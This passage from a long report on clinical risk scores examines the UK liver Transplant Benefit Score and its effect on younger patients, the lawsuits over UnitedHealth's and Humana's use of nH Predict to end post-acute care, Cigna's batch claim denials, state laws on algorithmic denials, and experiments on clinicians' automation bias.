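Most of the scores described so far predict how likely a patient is to do badly. The Transplant Benefit Score is meant to predict how much a particular liver would help a particular patient. It combines two statistical models, one of survival on the waiting list and one of survival after a transplant. Each starts from a baseline curve showing the share of patients still alive at each point in time, then adjusts the curve for the patient's characteristics. The area under the curve over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period. The score is the difference:

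benefit score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

A patient expected to live 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it would score 1,300. The policy lists 16 characteristics of the patient and six of the donor.

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Patient's history | Age, disease group, year of registration, whether in hospital, previous abdominal surgery |
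| Patient's current condition | Creatinine, bilirubin, sodium, albumin, clotting time (INR), fluid in the abdomen, kidney support |
| Patient, liver cancer only | Hepatitis C, highest level of the tumour marker AFP, size of the largest tumour, number of tumours |
| Donor | Age, cause of death, diabetes, type of donor, blood group compatibility, whether the liver is suitable for splitting between two patients |

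The score currently ranks patients only for livers donated after brain death, so the type of donor has no effect. Waiting time is not an input. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that research found waiting time did not help identify the patients with the greatest need or the most to gain.

The designers chose this score after simulating the alternatives. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe testing three rules on patients whose records they had not used to build the models. The first rule ranked patients by expected survival without a transplant, the second by expected survival after one, and the third by the difference. They compared the rules on waiting-list deaths and years of life, and judged the third best overall.

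The five-year limit matters most for young patients. In a hypothetical case, a woman of 30 and a man of 65 are both suitable for the same liver, and their doctors know exactly how long each will live.

| | Woman, 30 | Man, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2 years | 6 months |
| Survival with this liver | 35 years | 12 years |
| Years the score counts with this liver | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit score | 3 years (1,096 days) | 4.5 years (1,644 days) |
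| Gain over a whole lifetime | 33 years | 11.5 years |

The man ranks first, although the woman would gain almost three times as many years. This may still be the right choice, because she can probably wait for another liver and he cannot. But if she gets worse until she too has only six months left, her score rises only to 4.5 years, the same as his, because the decades she would live after the fifth year don't count. The limit removes the advantage that younger patients would otherwise get from living longer after a transplant, though it does not by itself put older patients ahead of younger ones who are equally close to death.

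### What surgeons and physicians still decide

Clinicians assess each patient, decide whether to put her on the list, and then supply the data from which the software calculates her score. Centres are supposed to update each patient's record at least every three months. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) counted 481 patients on the main list on 29 October 2025. Centres had sent no data in the previous two months for 111 of them (23%), including 40 for whom they had sent none for more than 90 days. The share of patients whose records were more than 90 days out of date was 14% at Leeds and zero at Edinburgh. A patient whose blood tests have worsened since the last update will usually have too low a score.

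When a liver becomes available, the top-ranked patient's centre has 45 minutes to accept or decline it. The surgeon weighs the risks of accepting this liver against the risk of waiting for another. If she declines, the offer passes to the next patient in the ranking, who may be at a different hospital.

Surgeons often decline livers offered to named patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers 9,915 such offers between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding part of 2020. In 6,788 of them, the liver was eventually transplanted into the named patient or someone else. Only about 2,600 livers went to the named patients on the two ordinary adult lists, so centres must have declined thousands of livers for one patient that another later received. Sixty-nine patients had 11 or more offers, and one had 34. High-ranking patients usually keep their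 place after a refusal, which may make it easier for surgeons to wait for a better liver.

Centres also regain some choice when all of them decline a liver for its named patients. The scheme then offers the liver again by a fast track, and a centre that accepts can choose the recipient. Surgeons transplanted 777 livers this way, 23% of all those transplanted through the two adult lists or the fast track. During the first wave of COVID-19, from March to July 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant let centres consider any clinically urgent patient for each liver, then went back to offering livers for named patients.

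The score therefore determines which patient is offered a liver, and a clinician decides whether to accept it. A surgeon can override the ranking by declining an offer for her patient, but she cannot move a patient up if she thinks the score ranks him too low.

### Appeals about who joins the list

Clinicians can ask a national panel to let a patient join the list when she does not meet the usual criteria, but approval gives her no priority in the ranking. The panel has a non-voting chair and representatives of the seven centres. Each centre has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, which cannot vote. Approval requires four votes. For a patient who is not in immediate danger, the panel aims to decide within five working days.

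From 2011 to 2020, the centres submitted 149 appeals, about 15 a year, while more than 1,000 patients joined the list in a typical year. The panel approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and the centres withdrew two. Most of the patients it declined had cancers that were likely to return or spread. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant. Ten others came off the list because they had become too ill, and two died waiting.

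Among the adults who had a transplant, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with about 95% and 83% nationally for a first, non-emergency transplant. This comparison somewhat overstates the panel's success, because its patients had a median age of 39, compared with about 55 for adults joining the list. Still, the results suggest that the ordinary criteria exclude some patients who would do well, and that clinicians who examine individual cases can identify them. No equivalent panel has examined complaints about a patient's rank.

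### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplant did not get worse. Several of them helped design the scheme. They compared periods before and after its introduction, so other changes in care could explain some of the improvement, but the result is what they had expected from their simulations.

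The longer record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the yearly groups since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic accounts for some of this variation, since four centres temporarily stopped adult transplants in the winter of 2020–21. The supply of livers also affects the figure, and the score can only change who gets them. Of the patients who joined in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year, near the bottom of the range since 2018.

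A national ranking could also waste livers if offers took too long to reach a willing surgeon. Mehew, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that the odds of a liver donated after brain death going unused were 1.24 times as high after the scheme began as before (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.53), after adjustment for the donor's characteristics. But the odds rose by a similar factor, 1.27, for livers donated after circulatory death, which the scheme did not cover. The cause therefore probably affected both kinds of liver.

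### Why older patients rank higher

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations criticised how the scheme treats age. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. The organisations quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score favours older patients because it predicts that they benefit more. The study combined the ages and blood tests of patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit with synthetic values for the other inputs.

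| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual measure, UKELD, but the older patients' median benefit score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the United Kingdom's minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Allocation scores in the United States and in Eurotransplant, which covers several European countries, favoured neither age group.

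Almost all of the difference comes from the waiting-list model. Predicted survival differs between the groups by about 600 days without a transplant and by 26 days after one. The central factual question is therefore whether a patient of 65 dies that much sooner without a transplant than a patient of 35 with the same test results.

Past records may not reliably show how long a patient would live without a transplant, because nobody can observe this once she has had one. If surgeons before 2018 were quicker to operate on young patients who were deteriorating, the young patients left on the list would have been more stable, and a model trained on their records could overestimate how long young patients can wait. Attia and colleagues caution that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate.

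On the other hand, as the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, mortality became similar across ages and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. This suggests that the older patients had been in greater danger. The old system may have underestimated their risk. If so, part of what younger patients lost was an advantage they should not have had.

However, equal death rates leave out much of what the younger patients lose. In the organisations' statement, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second. The score gives no weight to quality of life. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should reduce deaths on the waiting list and increase the years of life gained from donated livers. The score fits the second aim less well, because it stops counting after five years and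 so cannot measure most of the years a young recipient gains. The organisations attribute the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and ask NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider it now that more exists.

### Correcting the score

Besides the problem with age, the score gave implausible results for some patients, including some with liver cancer, according to a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia and colleagues. Models trained on past patients can produce such results because the patients on a waiting list are a selected group. For example, doctors list people with liver cancer mainly when the tumours are small and few, so the records contain little information about how cancer affects survival in general.

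In defence of the scheme, Allen and colleagues write that NHS Blood and Transplant keeps the score up to date and investigates signs that it may disadvantage some patients. The organisation re-estimated both models in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, even though this had been a statistically significant predictor. PSC Support says an adjustment for liver cancer patients followed, and asks whether it has worked.

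Clinicians review the ranking through committees, which examine results for groups of patients and change the rule for everyone. The process can be slow. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to a draft formal review, the draft acknowledged that changes agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place.

### A rule for everyone and an error for one patient

The case for a binding rule is unusually strong when organs are scarce. A surgeon who gives a liver to her own patient denies it to someone else, often a stranger in another city. However conscientiously she judges her own patients, she cannot compare them with patients whose records she has never seen. Under the old system, seven teams could each have chosen fairly among their own patients while someone with a stronger claim died at another centre. A single rule gives two patients with the same recorded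 facts the same rank, wherever they live and however forcefully their doctors argue for them.

Critics can also test a written rule, and public pressure can then change it. Attia and colleagues could calculate how age changed the score, which nobody could have done for the unwritten judgements of seven transplant teams. The old rule for donor hearts placed children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. After doctors and families objected that children waited five times as long as adults, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

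This argument works fully only if outsiders understand the rule. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the inputs to the liver score, but the patient organisations say the weight of each input is unclear and want independent experts to review the calculation. A patient who knows that age counts still cannot tell whether her own score is right.

The main objection is that nobody is well placed to notice a mistake about one person. Doctors who admitted chest-pain patients despite a low HEART score had those patients in front of them and could act on what the score missed. A transplant surgeon sees the offers her patients receive. If a wrong blood result or a software fault puts one of them too low, nothing happens, and from the hospital this looks the same as a correct low rank. Her right to decline an offer protects patients from an unsuitable liver but does nothing for a patient who should have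 had an offer and did not. (It also bears on whether a clinician is meaningfully involved in the decision, as European and UK data-protection law can require.)

One such fault occurred on 11 September 2019, when an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver software. The change altered how many patients appeared in the ranking as candidates for a named offer. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. Late updates from the centres are a more ordinary source of error and can affect a patient's rank for months.

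Centres still allocate some livers themselves. PSC Support calls these livers a "lifeline" because they let doctors help patients whom the national score disadvantages, and it wants centres to keep control of them until a revised national scheme has proved fair. But these livers have about twice the risk of graft failure, so a young patient whose score is too low may have to accept a riskier transplant to avoid a long wait.

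The 2025 review proposed larger changes. According to PSC Support, the draft recommended a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to the usual measure of severity. The score would also give extra points to patients with certain diagnoses and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Without the change to age, a need-based score would keep most of the advantage that older patients had in the Edinburgh analysis, because nearly all of it came from predicted survival without a transplant, which is itself a measure of need.

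The draft also proposed a tool for calculating a patient's score and an appeals process for patients who think their rank is wrong. PSC Support argues that appeals can work only if patients can see and understand their scores. Appeals would reintroduce some of the discretion that the scheme removed, and could favour patients whose doctors have the time to make a case. A national panel would limit that risk better than letting each centre decide, because it could compare requests from all seven.

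Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter and the 2024 study of age. There seems to have been no public announcement by December 2026 that a new liver score was in use.

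## Nursing and rehabilitation after hospital: the dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Patients insured by UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, are suing over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that its predictions decided when their coverage ended, while the company says doctors decided. As of December 2026, no court appears to have settled the question. When an American insurer stops paying for a stay in a nursing facility, the written notice it must give the patient does not have to mention whether a score played any part.

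The dispute concerns post-acute care, or treatment after a hospital stay, such as daily nursing or physical therapy in a skilled nursing facility. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with the federal government. A company called naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for several insurers, started working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it the following year.

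### From a predicted stay to a notice that coverage will end

According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the software's estimates: how long the patient will stay in the facility, how much therapy she will have, how much function she will regain, how likely she is to return to hospital and what help she will need afterwards. The software also shows where similar patients went when they left.

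The predicted length of stay is a risk score, because it estimates the size of a future outcome. How long similar patients stayed can differ from how long they needed to stay, because past stays depended partly on when insurers stopped paying. If insurers ended some stays too early, a model trained on those records would tend to predict stays that are too short, much as Optum's cost model scored patients with low spending as healthy.

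Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, she can get only as an inpatient there. A prediction made at admission cannot show whether she still meets that test on day 15, when the facility has two weeks of notes on her condition.

By UnitedHealth Group's account, the process runs as follows:

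1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the prediction to plan the patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review. The coordinator has the final say over that date.
2. On that date the coordinator collects records from the facility. She can approve more days but cannot refuse them.
3. If she cannot establish that the stay is still medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
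4. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict, and approves or denies further coverage.

After a denial, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Glennette Kell, one of the patients suing, says she learned on 14 September 2023 that her coverage would end on 16 September. Patients can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions for Medicare. During the appeal, they have to choose between leaving the facility and risking a bill they may not be able to pay.

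If the process works as the company describes, the score cannot end anyone's coverage, but it could affect when coverage ends because it influences when reviews take place. Suppose that each time a medical director reviews a patient who still needs care, there is a 10% chance of wrongly ending her coverage. Having three reviews instead of one would raise her risk of a wrongful denial from 10% to 27% (1 − 0.9³), even if no medical director ever saw a prediction.

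The safeguard also depends on how much time the medical directors have. naviHealth employs about 122 of them and about 1,500 coordinators who handle continuing stays. If each coordinator referred one case a day, each director would have about 12 to decide, with roughly 40 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If each coordinator referred four, the time per case would fall to about 10 minutes. The company does not give the actual number of referrals in its account.

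### What the patients allege and what the company answers

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, he began physical therapy after weeks of immobility, and UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 to 20 July. It then told him that more days in the facility were not medically necessary. His physical therapist's notes described paralysis and weakness. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

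His story could fit either a score that overrode his doctors or a medical director who read the notes and misjudged them. The two sides disagree about which process led to such denials.

| Question | What the patients allege | What UnitedHealth states | What others have reported or found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends coverage? | nH Predict, in place of doctors' judgement | Medical directors, under Medicare's criteria | No finding yet |
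| Can staff depart from the prediction? | The company disciplines and dismisses those who do | Coordinators use their clinical judgement to schedule reviews | The news outlet STAT reported a 2023 target for stays within 1% of the predicted days |
| Who sees the prediction? | Patients and their doctors rarely do, and staff refuse requests because it is "proprietary" | Facilities, coordinators, patients and families | No finding yet |
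| Where does naviHealth use it? | In decisions about post-acute care generally | In skilled nursing facilities, not in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals | The court accepted this when it limited the documents the patients could obtain |

The reported 1% target is the most specific evidence that staff had reason to follow the score. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) that the target came from naviHealth's internal documents. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, coordinators would have almost no room for judgement. It makes more sense as a target for the average across many patients, which would let a coordinator approve a long stay for one patient if others left early. Even then, she would have a reason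 to end some stays sooner to keep the average on target.

That pressure would fall first on the coordinators, who by the company's account cannot deny coverage. They could still refer more cases, or refer them earlier. Similar pressure on the medical directors would matter more, and patients allege it in a parallel case against Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth. The *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025) includes their claim that naviHealth forced both nurses and physicians to "adhere precisely" to the software's output, which, if true, would mean the physicians' reviews were nominal.

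A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This does not show which of the two caused the increase, because an insurer that hires a specialist company to look for unnecessary care will probably deny more of it, with or without a predictive model. UnitedHealth says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorisation, the approval of care before it starts, since May 2023. Comparing prior-authorisation denials before and after that date could help separate the software's effect from naviHealth's.

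### A broken promise instead of a wrong denial

Federal law bars most state-law claims over Medicare Advantage, and on 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims for that reason. He let them continue with two claims, for breach of contract and for breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient was entitled to more care.

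Under the ruling, the central issue in the case is whether the score informed decisions or made them. The patients could therefore win without proving that any denial was medically wrong, or lose even if many were. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

UnitedHealth then asked to begin with the named patients' own cases, limiting the first stage to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in them. The court refused. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, set out what the company had to hand over:

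- its policies and training materials on skilled nursing claims since January 2017, more than two years before it started using the software
- documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, including its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- records of the pay, performance reviews and discipline of care coordinators and of medical directors who make post-acute care recommendations, back to November 2017
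- documents on the savings it expected in post-acute care from buying naviHealth
- documents from government investigations into its use of AI in post-acute claims, and from its internal AI review board's oversight of nH Predict
- the names and contact details of the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

If coordinators lost pay or jobs for exceeding predicted stays, the employment records should show it, and that would bear directly on whether staff were free to disagree. The doctors and coordinators in the 300 cases can testify about what they saw and how long they spent.

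Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to order the release of the model's source code, its underlying data, or the rules and medical guidelines behind it. Without them, the patients cannot run the software on altered records to see how its predictions change. They may not need to, because the dispute is about what people did with the predictions. Comparing the predicted discharge dates with the dates when coverage ended would be more informative. If denials cluster on the predicted date among patients in very different condition, the score was probably driving them. Clustering alone would be weaker evidence, because an accurate model would also predict when patients stop needing care, and because coordinators use the predictions to schedule reviews.

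The order did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage. Judge Elkins left that for a later stage.

In August 2026 the patients were arguing that everyone in the proposed class had paid too much for insurance that lacked the promised review (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the new defence on 1 September. The defence could defeat the claim for overpaid premiums, but the patients also seek compensation for the breaches themselves.

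In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the case as a class action, and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may also move, because at the September hearing Judge Elkins extended the deadline for the patients' expert evidence and asked both sides to propose other changes.

### The parallel case against Humana

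Humana members sued the company in Kentucky in December 2023 over the same software. Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says physicians made every denial individually. It adds that the proposed class probably includes millions of members for whom nobody used nH Predict, among them at least one plaintiff.

People with a complaint about Medicare benefits normally have to complete a long series of administrative appeals before they can sue. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) found that the contract and good-faith claims against Humana were exempt because they were separate from any decision about benefits. The members said they had paid premiums for an individual assessment and received an automated one, and a member could make that complaint even if she had never submitted a claim for benefits.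 Claims for unjust enrichment and fraud also survived, so the Humana case is broader than the one in Minnesota.

The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) required the members to request class certification by 15 October 2026 and gives Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond. The topics for evidence in this case include the nH Predict outputs for individual patients, which would be needed to compare predictions with denials.

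### The alleged 90% error rate

News reports and social media posts often repeat the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The patients make this claim in the first paragraph of their complaint but offer little support for it. They later allege, without naming a source, that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials. They make this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet document. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% can refer only to denials that someone appealed.

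Appeals provide almost no information about the error rate among all denials when patients appeal so few of them. If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and 180 of those 200 appeals succeed, nobody has checked the other 99,800. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

The 0.2% figure is doubtful because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. For Medicare Advantage, Potter cites 3.2 million denials of prior authorisation in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The table shows how the overall error rate would depend on the denials that nobody appealed, assuming that every successful appeal corrected an error and every failed one upheld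 a correct denial.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Overall error rate if 0.2% appeal and 90% win | Overall error rate if 12% appeal and 80% win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 53.6% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
| All | almost 100% | 97.6% |

The Medicare Advantage figures show that insurers reversed, or had to reverse, nearly one denial in ten, about 300,000 a year. But the figures cover every insurer and every kind of treatment that needs prior approval, and most of the denials had nothing to do with nH Predict.

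Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, since doctors are more likely to help with appeals they expect to win. This would make the error rate among unappealed denials lower than 90%. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, or have no relative to do it for them. That group could be large among patients recovering from strokes and broken hips.

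A reversal also doesn't always mean that the original denial was a mistake. An appeal may succeed because the doctor sends records the insurer had not seen. The patients themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when an appeal reaches a judge, so that no case goes further. If so, some reversals reflect the company's legal strategy and are weak evidence about the patient's condition.

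The complaint's 90% figure also counts only appeals to the insurer and to administrative law judges. It leaves out appeals to Quality Improvement Organizations, which come between those two stages and handle urgent disputes over the end of a nursing stay. Several of the named patients lost appeals there, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry more than once each. Glennette Kell won one on 27 September 2023 but lost the next on 10 October, when the same organisation found she no longer needed skilled care. These results do not give a reversal rate either, because lawyers do not choose named patients for being typical.

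Measuring the accuracy of nH Predict would require comparing predicted days with needed days for all patients, including those whose coverage continued. A count of wrongful denials, even a perfect one, would not measure accuracy, because denials also depend on how people use the predictions. Staff could wrongly apply a model that is accurate on average to patients who are exceptions, or careful doctors could ignore a model that predicts badly.

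Independent clinicians could estimate what share of denials were wrongful by examining a random sample of denials, appealed or not, without seeing the predictions. With 300 cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. The court has ordered UnitedHealth to identify the staff involved in 300 cases but has not ordered such a review.

### Cigna's batch denials

Review can be nominal even when a doctor signs every denial, as with the insurer Cigna's PxDx system. PxDx checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. It is not a risk score, because it predicts nothing about the patient. Claims that do not match go to a company doctor, who signs the denials. According to Potter's summary of the complaint in a California lawsuit, doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second.

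ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to open a patient's file. Cigna says the system speeds up payment for routine tests and procedures and does not prevent patients from getting care, because the review takes place after treatment, though patients may still have to pay the bill if a claim is denied.

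No one has published comparable times for naviHealth's medical directors. Cigna's example shows that the score could effectively decide even if, as UnitedHealth states, only physicians issue denials. The time medical directors spend on each case, and the share of referred cases in which they approve more days, would be better evidence. A high approval rate would suggest that the directors exercise judgement, while a rate near zero would need an explanation.

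### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, a federal regulation has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case. Most of the denials that the patients in the Minnesota case describe came before the regulation took effect.

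In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained how the regulation applies to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end her care based on that prediction alone. Someone must reassess her condition before the insurer issues the termination notice, and she must no longer meet the requirements for that level of care. The guidance prohibits the practice the patients allege but permits the one UnitedHealth describes.

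If a patient appeals the end of her nursing care, the regulation also requires the insurer to give her a detailed explanation that includes the coverage rule and the facts about her case that led to the decision. The insurer has the burden of proving that ending coverage was correct. It does not have to disclose the predicted length of stay or whether the reviewer had seen it. A reviewer who started from the prediction could therefore write an explanation that cites only the clinical notes.

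### California's SB 1120 and the laws that followed

California went further with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software used in the review may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers must describe the software's use and oversight in their written policies, let regulators inspect it and periodically review its results.

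Other states have since adopted their own versions, which differ in how much influence they allow the software:

- **Texas** (September 2025) bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", and lets the state audit their systems.
- **Maryland** (October 2025) has rules much like California's and requires insurers to report whether they used software in making a denial.
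- **Nebraska** (January 2026) forbids insurers to use an algorithm as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, and requires them to disclose that they use one.
- **Arizona** (July 2026) requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Arizona's wording comes closest to prohibiting nominal review, because it covers what the doctor does as well as who signs. A ban on using algorithms as the sole basis for a denial is easier to satisfy, because an insurer could cite a doctor's brief look at the file as a second basis. The Texas rule is stricter as written, but it is open to dispute whether it covers software that only schedules a review or selects cases for a doctor.

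These state laws would probably not have helped the patients in the nH Predict cases. Federal law overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, which is also why the patients' claims under state insurance statutes failed. State insurance law also does not cover many large employers' health plans. For people in Medicare Advantage, the main protections are the federal regulation, the appeals that few of them use, and whatever their plan documents promise. An insurer could weaken that last protection by removing from the documents any description of who makes the decision.

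## Experiments on whether clinicians correct a wrong score

A law that requires a doctor to make the final decision protects patients from a wrong score only if the doctor notices that it is wrong. Researchers have tested how often clinicians notice, mostly by giving them written cases that include a wrong prediction.

Clinicians can trust a score too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clinician with this bias may act on a false alarm, or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person using it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and similar tasks, and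 aversion in forecasts of how people will behave. Most experiments with clinicians concern diagnosis, while most risk scores are forecasts, so clinicians may trust the scores somewhat less than the experiments suggest.

### Cases with a wrong prediction attached

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states nine cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Predictions from a standard model, with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop.

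Much of the same team later found a similar loss with a model's own mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine states to choose treatments for patients with the same condition. The clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diseases, with 50 as the threshold for "likely". Using the patients' established diagnoses, the researchers picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, most of them wrong, and made sure that every clinician's cases included some of the 28. Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the software hid the predictions in the mostly wrong group. The table covers the clinicians who saw every prediction, and its last column is the average of the other two, weighted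 by the number of predictions.

| Share of correct decisions | 28 mostly wrong predictions | 107 mostly right predictions | All 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 91% | 74% |
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinicians who saw the prediction | 50% | 81% | 75% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and right ones raised it by 5, which supports the 2023 result. When the model was wrong, clinicians who saw its score still chose correctly half the time, while automatically following the score would have been correct one time in ten. But clinicians also departed from the model when it was right, which lowered their accuracy by 10 points compared with following it. The two effects almost cancelled out, so clinicians with the model did about as well overall as the model alone.

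In a trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to use AI also scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when its recommendations contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In 2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points per case. No group worked without ChatGPT,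 so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong, doctors who had first answered correctly gave up their answer about 35% of the time.

Researchers include many errors in these experiments so that they have enough to study. Where a model is usually right, the average harm per case can be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations after seeing the model's ordinary output. The model may have made few errors, so this low figure does not show that the pathologists were good at catching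 them. People also tend to follow a system more readily once they have seen it perform well, which could make a rare error harder to catch.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors did much better in an experiment that gave them a mannequin patient to examine. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation, presented as coming from an AI system, and chose again. The researchers had written all six recommendations, and two of them recommended doses that were dangerously high or low.

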